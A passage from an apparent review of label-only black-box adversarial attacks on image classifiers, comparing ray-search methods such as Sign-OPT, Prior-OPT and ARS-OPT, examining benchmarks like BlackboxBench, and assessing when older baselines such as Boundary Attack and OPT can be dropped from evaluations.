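PARS-OPT adds surrogate gradients, obtained as in Prior-OPT. It measures the slope along each one and includes the resulting components in both estimates. Only the random part of g₂ needs the length correction, because the measured slope along a surrogate direction is already correct. PARS-OPT also estimates how much of the true gradient the surrogates capture, and takes larger steps in m when they capture more.

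### What the faster rate assumes

Xu and colleagues proved that an idealised version of their method closes the gap between g(θ) and its minimum at a rate of O(1/T²), where T is the number of steps. For Sign-OPT they proved O(ln T/T). Going from 100 steps to 1,000 would shrink the first bound a hundredfold and the second less than sevenfold. The full statement of the theorem is

E[(g(θ_T) − g(θ*)) · (1 + (√γ₀/2) Σ√ζ_t)²] ≤ g(θ₀) − g(θ*) + (γ₀/2)‖θ₀ − θ*‖².

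Here θ* is the best direction and γ₀ is a positive constant that the attacker sets. The sum has one term per step, so the squared bracket grows like T² when ζ_t stays constant.

The theorem assumes that g is smooth and convex. The convexity assumption is a serious problem because g depends only on the direction of θ, not its length. If g is finite and continuous in every direction, it is bounded above, and a convex function that is bounded above along an entire line must be constant along it. So g could be convex only if the boundary were equally far away in every direction, which would leave nothing to search for. The analysis of score-based attacks by Cheng, Wu and Zhu also assumed convexity and left the non-convex case to future work. Sign-OPT's original theorem did not assume convexity, but it guaranteed only that the gradient of g would become small.

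Even for a convex g, the guarantee would be too weak to be useful at ordinary budgets. With 200 directions per step, 10,000 queries allow fewer than 50 steps, and each √ζ_t is about 0.00085/√L̂ on a 224 by 224 image. With these values, the theorem can't guarantee that plain ARS-OPT will close even 0.1% of the gap, whatever γ₀ is. The case for using the attack therefore has to come from experiments, though the theory does explain where the design came from.

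### How much of the gain is momentum?

Xu and colleagues ran their attacks on 1,000 ImageNet images. The table shows the mean Euclidean distortion after 10,000 queries for untargeted attacks and 20,000 for targeted ones. "Subspace" means the attack drew its random directions at 56 by 56 pixels.

| | Extra help | Inception-v4, untargeted | Swin, untargeted | Inception-v4, targeted | Swin, targeted |
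|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-OPT | none | 8.79 | 9.90 | 16.28 | 19.95 |
| ARS-OPT | none | 9.30 | 7.21 | 12.69 | 6.96 |
| QEBA | subspace | 3.66 | 7.02 | 9.25 | 8.91 |
| ARS-OPT | subspace | 3.92 | 3.99 | 7.38 | 3.79 |
| Prior-OPT | two surrogates | 3.12 | 4.90 | 17.98 | 18.33 |
| PARS-OPT | two surrogates | 3.05 | 3.23 | 12.32 | 6.90 |
| PARS-OPT | both | 3.45 | 3.85 | 8.33 | 4.80 |

Comparing ARS-OPT with Sign-OPT, with no extra help, is the fairest test of the new search. In untargeted attacks, ARS-OPT was 6% worse on Inception-v4 and 27% better on Swin. In targeted attacks it did better on both models, and on Swin its distortion was about a third of Sign-OPT's. Xu and colleagues credit the look-ahead direction with keeping targeted attacks out of local minima. That is plausible, but the two attacks also choose their step sizes differently, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect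 of momentum. HopSkipJump also beat Sign-OPT on Swin, with a distortion of 12.75, so a good part of ARS-OPT's margin there reflects Sign-OPT's poor performance.

On Inception-v4, the subspace had a larger effect than the new search, cutting ARS-OPT's untargeted distortion from 9.30 to 3.92. Xu and colleagues didn't give Sign-OPT the same subspace, although Shukla and colleagues had found in 2021 that Sign-OPT benefits from one. QEBA, which also searches a subspace, did slightly better than ARS-OPT with a subspace in this comparison and worse in the other three.

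Prior-OPT and PARS-OPT used the same surrogates, so they make a better-matched pair. PARS-OPT had lower distortion in all four columns, though only slightly on Inception-v4 in untargeted attacks. Its margin was wide in targeted attacks. Combining surrogates with a subspace did worse than surrogates alone in untargeted attacks and worse than the subspace alone in targeted ones, so the plain subspace version is the simpler and stronger baseline for targeted attacks.

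The results on CLIP show the same pattern. At 10,000 queries, the untargeted success rate was 19.4% for Sign-OPT, 30.7% for ARS-OPT, 73.4% for Prior-OPT with two surrogates and 78.8% for PARS-OPT with the same two. The surrogates account for most of PARS-OPT's lead of 59 percentage points over Sign-OPT. The new search added 11 points without surrogates and 5 with them. In the original CLIP experiment on Prior-OPT, Ma and colleagues used only images that CLIP and all five of their candidate surrogates classified correctly. This may have favoured attacks with surrogates, since it excluded images on which the models disagree. Xu and colleagues report identical figures for Sign-OPT and Prior-OPT, so they presumably used the same images.

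Prior-OPT's four authors all worked on ARS-OPT too. The evidence that surrogates help a ray search is strong, because the gains are large and appear on many models. The evidence for momentum is good for targeted attacks but weak for untargeted ones, where it comes from a single team's tests on a handful of models.

### A superseded algorithm and a surviving formulation

Every ray-search attack described here minimises the boundary distance g(θ), as OPT did in 2018. In the Sign-OPT paper, Cheng et al. called this "Cheng's formulation" and said they were keeping it. Ma et al. and Xu et al. define the same quantity and cite the same origin. In January 2026, Liu et al. still credited OPT with pioneering this line of work.

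Later methods dropped parts of OPT's algorithm. Sign-OPT stopped running a binary search for every direction, and ARS-OPT removed the line search. Prior-OPT and ARS-OPT again measure slopes of g by binary search, as OPT did, but only along the few directions that are likely to justify the queries.

A paper can therefore use OPT's objective and reasonably leave the 2018 algorithm out of its tables, provided that it includes Sign-OPT or a stronger descendant. Ma and colleagues say that ray search attracted less research for some years because its attacks had not overtaken those that move along the boundary. Prior-OPT and ARS-OPT have since revived it, so OPT's absence from a table does not mean that the approach failed.

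OPT, Sign-OPT, Prior-OPT and ARS-OPT share a formulation that requires them to measure g, so a defence that makes labels unreliable near the boundary could disrupt all four at once. Testing a defence against several of them therefore does not provide several independent tests.

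## 2021–2025: independent benchmarks and audits

Most of the comparisons so far come from teams promoting a new attack of their own. Three studies aimed instead to compare existing attacks. In the 2021 survey *Back in Black*, Kaleel Mahmood and colleagues collect published results and work out when two of them are comparable. Suya and colleagues sort attacks by what the attacker knows and rerun a few of the published comparisons. For BlackboxBench, Zheng and colleagues ran 13 label-only attacks, including Boundary Attack and OPT, in one codebase.

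None of these teams was promoting a new label-only attack, so they had less reason to favour one over another. But they weren't completely independent, since Mahmood's survey includes a transfer attack that Mahmood helped design, and Suya's team built one of its baselines on an earlier paper by Suya.

### When two success rates are comparable

Mahmood and colleagues summarise 20 black-box attacks from 2019 to 2021, seven of them label-only. They took the success rates from the original papers and ran no attacks themselves. One reason they give for the survey is that papers on new attacks often leave out other current ones, but they don't count how often this happens.

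Their main contribution is a rule for comparing success rates, which is needed because papers disagree about what counts as success. Mahmood and colleagues describe each definition with three switches, set to 0 or 1:

- w_c = 1 if the final image must get a wrong label (or the chosen label, in a targeted attack).
- w_q = 1 if the attack must finish within a budget of q queries.
- w_ε = 1 if the distortion must be no greater than ε in a stated norm.

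Two published rates are comparable if the switches match and the papers also used the same classifier, goal, norm and limits.

The survey's example of a misleading pair is Square Attack and ZO-ADMM, two score-based attacks whose developers ran untargeted tests on Inception-v3. Square Attack succeeded on 92.2% of images and ZO-ADMM on 100% (or 98%, according to the survey's own table). But ZO-ADMM only had to produce a wrong label, while Square Attack also had to keep the Euclidean distortion within 5. A wrong label is easy to get with no limit on distortion, so ZO-ADMM's higher rate doesn't show that it is the stronger attack.

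Square Attack and PPBA, a score-based attack that searches low frequencies, are a better-matched pair. Both have the same switches in the survey and untargeted results on ResNet-50 with a Euclidean limit of 5. Square Attack succeeded on 99.3% of images with an average of 616 queries, and PPBA on 84.8% with an average of 668. Under the rule, this is reasonable evidence that Square Attack is better.

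The rule can still miss differences in the query budget. The survey sets w_q to 0 for both attacks, as if neither had a budget, but every experiment stops after some number of queries. It also sets w_q to 0 for RayS, although Chen and Gu stopped each run at 10,000 queries. If the PPBA experiment stopped after fewer queries than the Square Attack experiment, that could explain part of the gap.

Even when the settings match, results vary between papers. The survey lists two success rates for the spatial version of QEBA in targeted attacks on ResNet-18, both with 10,000 queries and the same distortion limit. The original paper reported 74%, and a later paper by some of the same researchers reported 82%. Li and colleagues used only 50 image pairs in the original experiment, which gives a standard error of about six percentage points, so chance could easily account for the difference. A gap of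 eight points between two attacks in different papers is therefore weak evidence that one is better.

Few label-only results satisfy the rule. The seven attacks use five different combinations of switch settings. The survey gives only a median distortion for qFool and for one of its two GeoDA results, and Mahmood and colleagues object that a median doesn't show how many images were misclassified. This matters less for label-only attacks than for others, because most label-only attacks start from a misclassified image and keep it misclassified.

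The survey's table of label-only results on ImageNet can also mislead readers in two ways. It lists distortion limits of 0.001 for QEBA and 30 for SurFree as if both were Euclidean distances, but QEBA's limit is a mean squared change, equivalent to a Euclidean distance of about 12.3. SurFree's limit was therefore about 2.4 times as large, not 30,000 times. The table also marks a group of results at 500 queries as targeted, and the survey uses them to name SurFree the most query-efficient targeted attack. The targeted label must be a mistake, because the group includes GeoDA, which can't run targeted attacks, and Maho and colleagues' comparison of these attacks was untargeted.

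The tables include no results for Boundary Attack or OPT, so the survey provides no direct evidence for dropping either.

### Giving both attacks the same knowledge

Suya and colleagues searched the main security, machine-learning and computer-vision conferences from 2014 to 2023, followed up references, and ended with 164 attacks. They classified each by four things:

- whether the attacker can query the model before the final attempt;
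- whether the model returns only a label, scores for the top few labels, or scores for all of them;
- how closely the attacker's own data resemble the model's training data;
- whether the attacker has enough data to train a useful model.

They also note whether an attack relies on a ready-made surrogate.

OPT, Sign-OPT, HopSkipJump and RayS all need queries and labels but no data or surrogate models, so researchers can compare them without giving any of them an advantage in access. NonLinear-BA and a related attack called PSBA belong in a separate group because they also need data. Both follow HopSkipJump's procedure but draw their probes from a generative network, which the attacker must train on plenty of data like the target model's own. If PSBA beats HopSkipJump, some of the gain may come from that data.

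Suya and colleagues re-examined the comparison between Square Attack and ODS-RGF to show how much this can matter. Square Attack makes random changes to square patches of the image and keeps those that help. ODS-RGF takes its search directions from the gradients of surrogate models. In the published comparison, Square Attack had no surrogate models.

Suya and colleagues gave both attacks the same four surrogates. In their hybrid version of Square Attack, the attacker first builds an adversarial example on the surrogates and submits it. If that fails, the attacker runs ordinary Square Attack on the image.

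| | Square Attack | ODS-RGF | Square Attack with surrogates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 100% | 97.7% | 100% |
| Mean queries | 2,317 | 1,242 | 117 |

The hybrid needed about a tenth as many queries as ODS-RGF and succeeded slightly more often. Its average of 117 queries suggests that transfer alone was enough for nearly all images. If a successful transfer takes one query and every other image takes Square Attack's usual 2,317, about 95% of images needed only the first query. ODS-RGF used the surrogates in a more sophisticated way but did not try a direct transfer first.

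This contest was score-based, so its results don't apply directly to Boundary Attack or OPT. But the same thing happened among label-only attacks when Ma and colleagues gave the biased Boundary Attack a starting point from a surrogate model, and it matched SQBA at 1,000 queries. An old attack that loses to a surrogate-assisted one may be losing mainly because it lacks a surrogate.

#### A label-only attack against attacks that see a score

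Attacks that use less information can also be useful baselines. Among the 164 attacks, Suya and colleagues found only one designed for a service that returns scores for just the top few labels. It was a version of NES, which estimates a gradient from scores at random points. They built a second by adapting Square Attack.

The task was targeted, with up to 100,000 queries and only the top label's score visible. If an attack started from an ordinary image of a cat, the score for "bus" would be hidden, so the attacker couldn't tell whether a change had made "bus" more likely. Both attacks therefore start from an image of the target class and move it towards the original while keeping the target label on top. The fixed threshold that NES used to decide when to shrink the distortion made the adapted Square Attack less effective, so its threshold instead starts at 1 and halves whenever ten attempts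 in a row fail.

The adapted Square Attack did much better than NES as the number of queries grew. But SignFlip, which ignored the score and used only the label, beat the adapted Square Attack at most query budgets, though seemingly not at smaller ones. Suya and colleagues reported 20% success within 10,000 queries for the best label-only attack and over 30% for their own, apparently at the same budget.

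An attacker who can see a score can always ignore it, so a score-based attack that loses to the label-only SignFlip uses the extra information poorly. The adapted Square Attack would have looked like a clear advance if the test had left out SignFlip. The result is also a reason to keep SignFlip as a baseline in label-only research.

#### An untested pair

Suya and colleagues also compared RayS with the Bayesian attack by Shukla and colleagues, whose 2021 paper hadn't included RayS even though RayS had appeared at the same conference a year earlier. In untargeted attacks on Inception-v3, the Bayesian attack had the higher success rate throughout its budget of 1,000 queries. This supports the claim that it is strong at very small budgets, at least compared with RayS. Suya and colleagues couldn't get the Bayesian attack to work at all with a target class.

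### BlackboxBench: thirteen attacks in one codebase

Zheng and colleagues divided their 13 label-only attacks into two groups. The random-search group contains Boundary Attack, the Evolutionary Attack, GeoDA, SignFlip and RayS. The gradient-estimation group contains OPT, Sign-OPT, HopSkipJump, QEBA, NonLinear-BA, PSBA, Triangle Attack and CISA. The grouping is rough, since GeoDA does estimate the boundary's normal and Triangle Attack doesn't estimate a gradient.

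They split each attack into the same four steps: choose a starting point, query the model, generate a change, and decide whether to accept it. The attacks share all code except the parts that make each one distinct. This removes one source of doubt that affected earlier comparisons, in which each team combined code from several sources.

The tests covered six CIFAR-10 networks and eight ImageNet networks, including five adversarially trained ones. They included untargeted and targeted attacks under both the maximum norm and the Euclidean norm. The distortion limit was 0.03 in the maximum norm, and in the Euclidean norm it was 3 for ImageNet and 1 for CIFAR-10. Untargeted attacks could use 10,000 queries per image. Targeted attacks could use 100,000, because most targeted attacks would have failed on every image with 10,000. The target was always the class in the middle of the model's ranking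 for that image, which avoids the easiest and hardest choices.

Testing every combination of 13 attacks, 14 models, two norms and two goals would take 728 evaluations. Zheng and colleagues report 630, an average of 45 per model. They seem to have left out seven of the 52 combinations of attack, norm and goal, perhaps because some attacks have no version for a particular norm or goal.

The benchmark used all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images and 1,000 ImageNet images, one per class. A success rate measured on 1,000 images has a standard error of at most 1.6 percentage points, compared with at most 5 for the 100-image samples in some earlier papers. Zheng and colleagues also repeated the ImageNet tests on five random sets of 1,000 images. Results for individual images of the same class varied widely, but the overall results barely changed and the attacks kept their relative ranking. The choice of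 images is therefore unlikely to explain the benchmark's rankings.

### CISA's lead and what it measures

On ResNet-50, success rates and query efficiency improved from the 2017 attacks to the 2022 ones. CISA, the newest of the 13 attacks, had the highest success rate and the lowest mean number of queries for both norms and both goals. The benchmark averages queries only over successful runs, but that can't explain CISA's low average, because CISA also succeeded most often.

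CISA, whose full name is Customized Iteration and Sampling Attack, works in two stages:

1. It uses a surrogate's gradients to build a first adversarial example, moving the image back and forth across the boundary to find a crossing with little distortion.
2. It then reduces the distortion by random sampling. It makes larger changes where the image tolerates them better, and adjusts its step size and the spread of its samples according to the results of earlier queries.

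Zheng and colleagues attribute CISA's results to its surrogate in one place and to its adaptive sampling and step sizes in another. They didn't run CISA without the surrogate, so the benchmark doesn't show how much each contributed. CISA's distortion fell fastest at the beginning, which suggests that the surrogate was responsible for much of the reduction, as it seems to have been in SQBA.

None of the other 12 attacks used a surrogate classifier, so CISA's result has the same weakness as ODS-RGF's. An attacker who has a good surrogate should probably prefer CISA to any of the 12. But the result doesn't show that CISA's search is better than HopSkipJump's or QEBA's, and it isn't a reason to drop either from tests without a surrogate. The biased Boundary Attack also uses a surrogate and would have been a fairer comparison, but the benchmark didn't include it.

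RayS was the best of the random-search group in both targeted and untargeted attacks. This is unsurprising for untargeted attacks in the maximum norm, since Chen and Gu and later teams had found the same. A plot of queries per image confirms it, with the random-search attacks in a separate band below the gradient-estimation attacks. It would be surprising if the result also held in the Euclidean norm, because to stay within a distortion of 3 on a 224 by 224 colour image, RayS would have to keep every change below 0.0077, or about two steps out of 255.

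The targeted result is even harder to explain. Zheng and colleagues report success rates above 70% for RayS and SignFlip in targeted maximum-norm attacks on defended ImageNet models. Yuan and colleagues later found that RayS couldn't reach the target class for a single ImageNet image in 10,000 queries. BlackboxBench allowed ten times as many queries, and its shared first step may have given RayS a starting image of the target class. But such a start helped only modestly when Yuan and colleagues tried it on CIFAR-100. Until someone resolves the conflict, BlackboxBench is weak support for using RayS as the main baseline in targeted attacks.

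### What the benchmark adds about OPT

Zheng and colleagues repeatedly describe two attacks, OPT and Sign-OPT, as weak. In untargeted maximum-norm attacks on ResNet-50, both still had a high mean squared change after many queries. QEBA, NonLinear-BA and PSBA did better, and their distortion fell at about the same rate. RayS and SignFlip reached low distortion quickly.

The gap was larger on defended models. Zheng and colleagues ran targeted maximum-norm attacks on two adversarially trained networks and on one that used random noise defence, which adds noise to every query. OPT and Sign-OPT often failed on every image, even with 100,000 queries. QEBA, NonLinear-BA and PSBA succeeded on about 40%. Adversarial training lowered success rates without much changing the number of queries, while random noise defence mainly forced attackers to use more queries.

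This evidence is useful because the best reason to keep an old attack is to check defences that might disrupt a faster one. If OPT can't fool a defended model at all, its failure doesn't show whether the defence works. OPT failed even with 100,000 queries, which allow about ten times as many updates as the earlier maximum-norm tests did.

The benchmark may have made OPT look worse than it should by setting β, the small step OPT uses to estimate slopes, to 0.001 instead of the 0.005 used in the 2018 experiments. The smaller step makes the estimates five times as sensitive to errors in the measured distances, unless a more precise binary search compensates. Zheng and colleagues say they used the original papers' recommended settings where there were any, so 0.001 may come from a later version of the code. Sign-OPT also did badly with the same β, even though it depends less on β because it uses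 only the sign of each slope. β is therefore unlikely to be the main problem.

This independent result agrees with those from the RayS and ADBA teams, so the case for dropping OPT from maximum-norm comparisons is now strong. The result counts almost as strongly against Sign-OPT, which is also a weak baseline in maximum-norm tests. RayS or SignFlip would be more informative. The Euclidean norm is different, because Sign-OPT did much better there in earlier experiments and the criticisms in BlackboxBench concern the maximum norm.

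### What it adds about Boundary Attack

The evidence on Boundary Attack is less specific. Boundary Attack is the only one of the 13 attacks from 2017, so the upward trend starts with it and is consistent with its being out of date. But the trend doesn't show how far behind it is in a particular norm or at a particular budget.

Half of the benchmark's settings use the maximum norm, for which Boundary Attack has no proper version. Suppose the attack alters a 224 by 224 colour image by exactly the Euclidean limit of 3. The typical change per value is then 3/388, about 0.0077. If the changes are distributed like random Gaussian noise, the largest is about 4.6 times that, or 0.036. This exceeds the maximum-norm limit of 0.03, so the image would count as a success in the Euclidean test but a failure in the maximum-norm test. Boundary Attack's maximum-norm failures are therefore no reason to leave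 it out of Euclidean comparisons.

The settings may also have worsened Boundary Attack's results in the Euclidean tests. Zheng and colleagues used Foolbox's default step sizes for all datasets, norms and goals, although Brunner and colleagues had found them unsuitable for small query budgets. The cap of 10,000 queries in untargeted attacks also stops Boundary Attack while it is still improving quickly. Targeted attacks were allowed enough queries to lessen both problems, so a Euclidean targeted result would be the benchmark's fairest test of Boundary Attack.

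Using the same code for every attack removes differences in implementation, but the comparison can still be unfair because a single set of parameters may suit one attack better than another. RayS avoids this problem because it has nothing to tune except its budget.

### Models, image sizes and newer attacks

Most of the early evidence against Boundary Attack and OPT comes from attacks on ResNet-50, which BlackboxBench suggests is one of the easier targets. To compare models, Zheng and colleagues divided each attack's mean query count by its success rate, so a higher score means the model is harder to attack. For example, an attack that uses 2,000 queries and succeeds half the time scores 4,000. For most attacks, the convolutional network ConvNeXt-T and the vision transformer ViT-B/16 were harder than ResNet-50 and VGG-19.

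They suggest that the harder models have smoother, less fragmented decision boundaries, so an image needs a larger perturbation before its label changes. Their evidence, a set of boundary plots through three randomly chosen images, illustrates this idea but doesn't establish it. Even so, an attack that is barely adequate on ResNet-50 could fail on a newer model, so the old gaps may not carry over unchanged.

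Image size also affects success rates. When Zheng and colleagues resized ImageNet images to between 32 and 400 pixels on each side and kept the maximum-norm limit at 0.03, all the attacks performed poorly on the small images. With fewer values to change, an attacker has fewer ways to reach the boundary and may need to change each value more. A success rate on 32 by 32 images is therefore a poor guide to the rate on full-sized images at the same limit.

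The benchmark covers label-only attacks only up to 2022, so it excludes later ones such as CGBA, ADBA, Prior-OPT, ARS-OPT and DPAttack. It also omits SurFree and Tangent Attack, which were already available. Researchers can use it to help show that an old attack has fallen behind RayS or QEBA, but not to decide which newer attack should replace those two. For that, they still rely mostly on tests by teams that were introducing their own attacks.

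## 2018–2026: which baselines papers kept, and whether indirect comparison is enough

BlackboxBench includes no attacks from after 2022, so most of the evidence on newer attacks comes from the papers that introduced them, and each team chose its own baselines. The table covers twelve papers that introduced an attack and one, PredCoin, that introduced a defence. The last column names the main baselines other than Boundary Attack and OPT.

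| Method introduced | Year | Norm | Queries per image, up to | Boundary Attack | OPT | Other baselines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT | 2018 | mostly Euclidean | about 260,000 | yes | – | Limited attack |
| HopSkipJump | 2019 | both | 25,000 | yes | yes | Limited attack |
| QEBA | 2020 | Euclidean | 20,000 | no | no | HopSkipJump |
| GeoDA | 2020 | Euclidean | 20,000 | yes | no | HopSkipJump, qFool |
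| RayS | 2020 | maximum | 10,000 (40,000 on defended models) | no | yes | HopSkipJump, Sign-OPT |
| PredCoin | 2021 | both | 50,000 | yes | no | HopSkipJump, Sign-OPT, SignFlip |
| SurFree | 2021 | Euclidean | 10,000 | no | no | HopSkipJump, GeoDA, QEBA |
| SQBA | 2024 | Euclidean | 1,000 | yes | no | HopSkipJump, Sign-OPT, biased Boundary Attack |
| ADBA | 2024 | maximum | 10,000 | no | yes | HopSkipJump, Sign-OPT, RayS |
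| Prior-OPT | 2025 | mostly Euclidean | 20,000 | no | no | eleven, including HopSkipJump, Sign-OPT and SurFree |
| ARS-OPT | 2025 | Euclidean | 20,000 | no | no | thirteen, including HopSkipJump, QEBA and Prior-OPT |
| DPAttack | 2026 | mostly maximum | 40,000 | no | no | HopSkipJump, Bounce, RayS, ADBA, TtBA |
| GuidedRay | 2026 | maximum | 5,000 | no | no | HopSkipJump, Bounce, RayS, Sign-OPT, Tangent Attack |

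Papers dropped the two oldest attacks, Boundary Attack and OPT, gradually. Two of the three 2020 papers left out OPT, but the ADBA paper still used it in 2024, and the SQBA paper used Boundary Attack that same year. None of the four papers from 2025 and 2026 used either. All eleven papers published after HopSkipJump used it as a baseline. The thirteen papers reviewed here are too few, and too far from a random sample, to show how common each choice was.

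### The reasons authors give

The QEBA, GeoDA and SurFree papers explain that they left out baselines because one they kept had already done better. Ma and colleagues made this a general rule in the Tangent Attack paper, writing that HopSkipJump outperforms Boundary Attack and "can be used as the baseline of hard-label attacks", although they ran Boundary Attack as well.

Later papers tend to criticise the old attacks without giving this as the reason for omitting them. Xu and colleagues write that Boundary Attack and its biased variant "remain highly inefficient in terms of query cost", yet they ran the biased variant and not the original. In the Prior-OPT paper, Ma and colleagues call Boundary Attack's query efficiency relatively low and say OPT needs many queries because of its binary searches. Liu and colleagues say Boundary Attack is inefficient because it searches blindly. Inefficiency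 is presumably why all three teams dropped Boundary Attack, but none says so when introducing its baselines.

Yuan and colleagues left out SQBA, Prior-OPT and DEAL (which trains its own model of decision boundaries in advance) because these "require additional resources unavailable to the evaluated attacks". The paper gives no reason for leaving out Boundary Attack and OPT, which need no such resources.

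Chen and Gu don't say why they tested RayS against OPT but not Boundary Attack. The reason is probably that Boundary Attack has no maximum-norm version.

Guo and colleagues made the opposite choice when they evaluated PredCoin. They counted Boundary Attack among four state-of-the-art attacks and tested it in both the Euclidean and maximum norms. They left Sign-OPT out of the maximum-norm tests because it was built for the Euclidean norm and succeeded on at most 21% of images at a distortion limit of 0.031. The same objection applies to Boundary Attack, whose median maximum-norm distortion on an undefended ImageNet model was 0.030 after 30,000 queries, compared with 0.007 for HopSkipJump and 0.003 for SignFlip.

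The 21% figure is open to question. Chen and Gu had found that Sign-OPT succeeded on 60.1% of CIFAR-10 images at the same limit with only 10,000 queries. The gap may arise because the two teams attacked different networks, but a low success rate on one network is a weak reason to leave an attack out of every comparison under that norm.

### When the indirect argument holds

The usual argument for omitting attack A as a baseline is that attack B beat A in an old experiment and attack C beat B in a new one, so C would beat A. This inference depends on B's lead over A carrying over to the new experiment.

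We can calculate how large the leads have to be. If A's distortion was m times B's in the old experiment, and B's was n times C's in the new one, then A's distortion in the new experiment would be mn times C's, provided nothing relevant had changed. If the change of setting can shrink A's disadvantage against B by a factor of up to k, C is still sure to beat A when mn is greater than k. With m = 1.2 and n = 1.1, a shift of 1.4 is enough to reverse the result, but with m = 8 and the same n, the shift would have to exceed 8.8.

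Which attack performs better can depend on the norm. In Guo and colleagues' ImageNet test at 30,000 queries, SignFlip's maximum-norm distortion was a tenth of Boundary Attack's, but its Euclidean distortion was almost twice as large (5.11 against 2.72). SignFlip's lower maximum-norm distortion would therefore have been a poor reason to drop Boundary Attack from a Euclidean comparison at that budget.

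Which attack does better can also depend on the attacker's goal. Xu and colleagues ran Sign-OPT and HopSkipJump on Swin Transformer with a budget of 10,000 queries. Sign-OPT had a lower mean distortion than HopSkipJump in untargeted attacks (9.90 against 10.64) but a higher one in targeted attacks (25.27 against 21.73).

Changing the query budget can reverse the ranking of two attacks. In Ma and colleagues' Prior-OPT experiments on the vision transformer ViT, Sign-OPT did worse than HopSkipJump at 2,000 queries (25.3 against 19.4, where lower is better) but better at 10,000 (4.57 against 5.64).

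Changing the dataset and model can also reverse the ranking of two attacks. In Yuan and colleagues' targeted tests at 5,000 queries, Bounce succeeded more often than HopSkipJump on CIFAR-10 but less often on ImageNet. In Chen and Gu's untargeted tests, HopSkipJump did much better than Sign-OPT on CIFAR-10 but worse on both ImageNet models.

Both links in the argument also require attackers with the same resources. In targeted attacks on Swin at 10,000 queries, Xu and colleagues found a mean distortion of 20.34 for the biased Boundary Attack, lower than for either HopSkipJump or Sign-OPT. But the biased Boundary Attack had a ResNet-50 surrogate and the other two had none, so the result is weak evidence of which search method is better. The SoK had overturned a published ranking of two score-based attacks simply by giving both the same surrogates.

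Finally, both papers have to run each attack with well-chosen settings and use its name for the same algorithm. The "Sign-OPT" in the Prior-OPT paper is a modified version whose random directions are at right angles to one another. This probably makes little difference, because 200 random directions in 150,528 dimensions are nearly at right angles anyway. CGBA is a more serious case, because it did well in its developers' tests but mostly failed in the DACES team's.

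### Rankings that reverse within one paper

Xu and colleagues' main ImageNet table is a good place to test the indirect argument, because it covers thirteen baselines on the same 1,000 images. The models are Inception-v4, a convolutional network, and Swin Transformer. These are the mean Euclidean distortions for seven of the baselines, none of which uses a surrogate:

| | Inception-v4, untargeted, 2,000 | Inception-v4, untargeted, 10,000 | Swin, untargeted, 2,000 | Swin, untargeted, 10,000 | Inception-v4, targeted, 10,000 | Swin, targeted, 10,000 |
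|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | 44.53 | 11.65 | 45.86 | 10.64 | 32.95 | 21.73 |
| Sign-OPT | 48.23 | 8.79 | 53.40 | 9.90 | 27.53 | 25.27 |
| GeoDA | 20.12 | 9.69 | 36.92 | 19.12 | – | – |
| SurFree | 38.48 | 13.82 | 34.28 | 13.06 | 39.00 | 29.73 |
| Evolutionary Attack | 42.66 | 10.84 | 49.24 | 15.74 | 27.39 | 23.76 |
| AHA | 42.06 | 8.52 | 46.76 | 17.02 | 16.49 | 18.76 |
| QEBA | 16.54 | 3.66 | 31.11 | 7.02 | 18.00 | 16.52 |

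In targeted attacks, Sign-OPT beat HopSkipJump on Inception-v4 but lost to it on Swin. GeoDA also beat HopSkipJump on Inception-v4 and lost to it on Swin, in untargeted attacks at 10,000 queries. On both models, SurFree beat HopSkipJump at 2,000 queries but lost to it at 10,000. In untargeted attacks at 10,000 queries, AHA had the second-lowest distortion of the seven methods on Inception-v4 and the second-highest on Swin.

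An indirect comparison built from these results can give the wrong answer. On Swin, HopSkipJump beat the Evolutionary Attack at 10,000 queries (10.64 against 15.74). On Inception-v4, GeoDA beat HopSkipJump (9.69 against 11.65). From these two results alone, a reader might conclude that GeoDA beats the Evolutionary Attack by a factor of 1.8 and makes it redundant. But on Swin, the Evolutionary Attack beat GeoDA (15.74 against 19.12).

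The table also gives a rough value for k. GeoDA's untargeted distortion at 10,000 queries was 0.83 times HopSkipJump's on Inception-v4 and 1.80 times on Swin, so the ratio changed by a factor of about 2.2. AHA's ratio changed by about as much, and no other surrogate-free attack's ratio changed more at that budget, targeted or untargeted. A lead of less than about twofold on one model is therefore a poor reason to drop the trailing attack from tests on another. This estimate comes from only two models, so the true range could be wider.

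The results for QEBA are more reassuring, since it beat HopSkipJump in every column, by a factor of 1.3 to 3.2. A lead is more likely to carry over when the newer attack keeps the old design and improves one inefficient step, as QEBA did with HopSkipJump. Sign-OPT improved OPT in the same way, whereas GeoDA and the Evolutionary Attack have little in common.

The Prior-OPT paper doesn't independently check these reversals, because its Inception-v4 baseline figures match those in the ARS-OPT paper after rounding and the two teams overlap. It does add results on a third model, ViT, where SurFree again led HopSkipJump at 2,000 queries (19.0 against 19.4) and trailed at 10,000 (6.30 against 5.64), though the gap at 2,000 is too small to mean much.

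### The gap that removed Boundary Attack and OPT

Three teams have found that Boundary Attack trails later attacks by more than these shifts. The results below are median Euclidean distortions in untargeted attacks on ResNet-50 with ImageNet images.

| Experiment | Queries | Boundary Attack | HopSkipJump | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump paper | 20,000 | 2.71 | 0.84 | 3.2 |
| GeoDA paper | 20,000 | 5.13 | 1.85 | 2.8 |
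| PredCoin paper | 30,000 | 2.72 | 1.02 | 2.7 |
| PredCoin paper | 50,000 | 2.71 | 0.84 | 3.2 |

The distortions differ between teams by up to a factor of two, even at the same budget, but the ratio stays close to three. It is larger at smaller budgets. At 5,000 queries, it was about 14 in the HopSkipJump paper and 6 in the GeoDA paper. The PredCoin results are especially useful because they come from 1,000 images and from a team that wasn't promoting an attack.

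The PredCoin results also help with the conflicting 2019 results for Boundary Attack. In the PredCoin test, Boundary Attack's median at 30,000 queries was 2.72. This agrees with the HopSkipJump paper's figure but not with the Sign-OPT paper's, where only a sixth of images were below 3.0 at that budget. The Sign-OPT paper therefore seems to have underestimated Boundary Attack. Even so, Sign-OPT's median in the PredCoin test was 1.13, less than half of Boundary Attack's, so its lead extends beyond 10,000 queries.

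These margins support Xu and colleagues' decision to omit Boundary Attack. At 10,000 queries on Inception-v4, ARS-OPT had a mean distortion of 9.30 and HopSkipJump 11.65, so Boundary Attack would need a distortion below 0.8 times HopSkipJump's to beat ARS-OPT. On ResNet-101 at the same budget, Boundary Attack's distortion was nearly eight times HopSkipJump's. That ratio would have to shrink almost tenfold between ResNet-101 and Inception-v4, far more than the factor of 2.2 seen between Inception-v4 and Swin.

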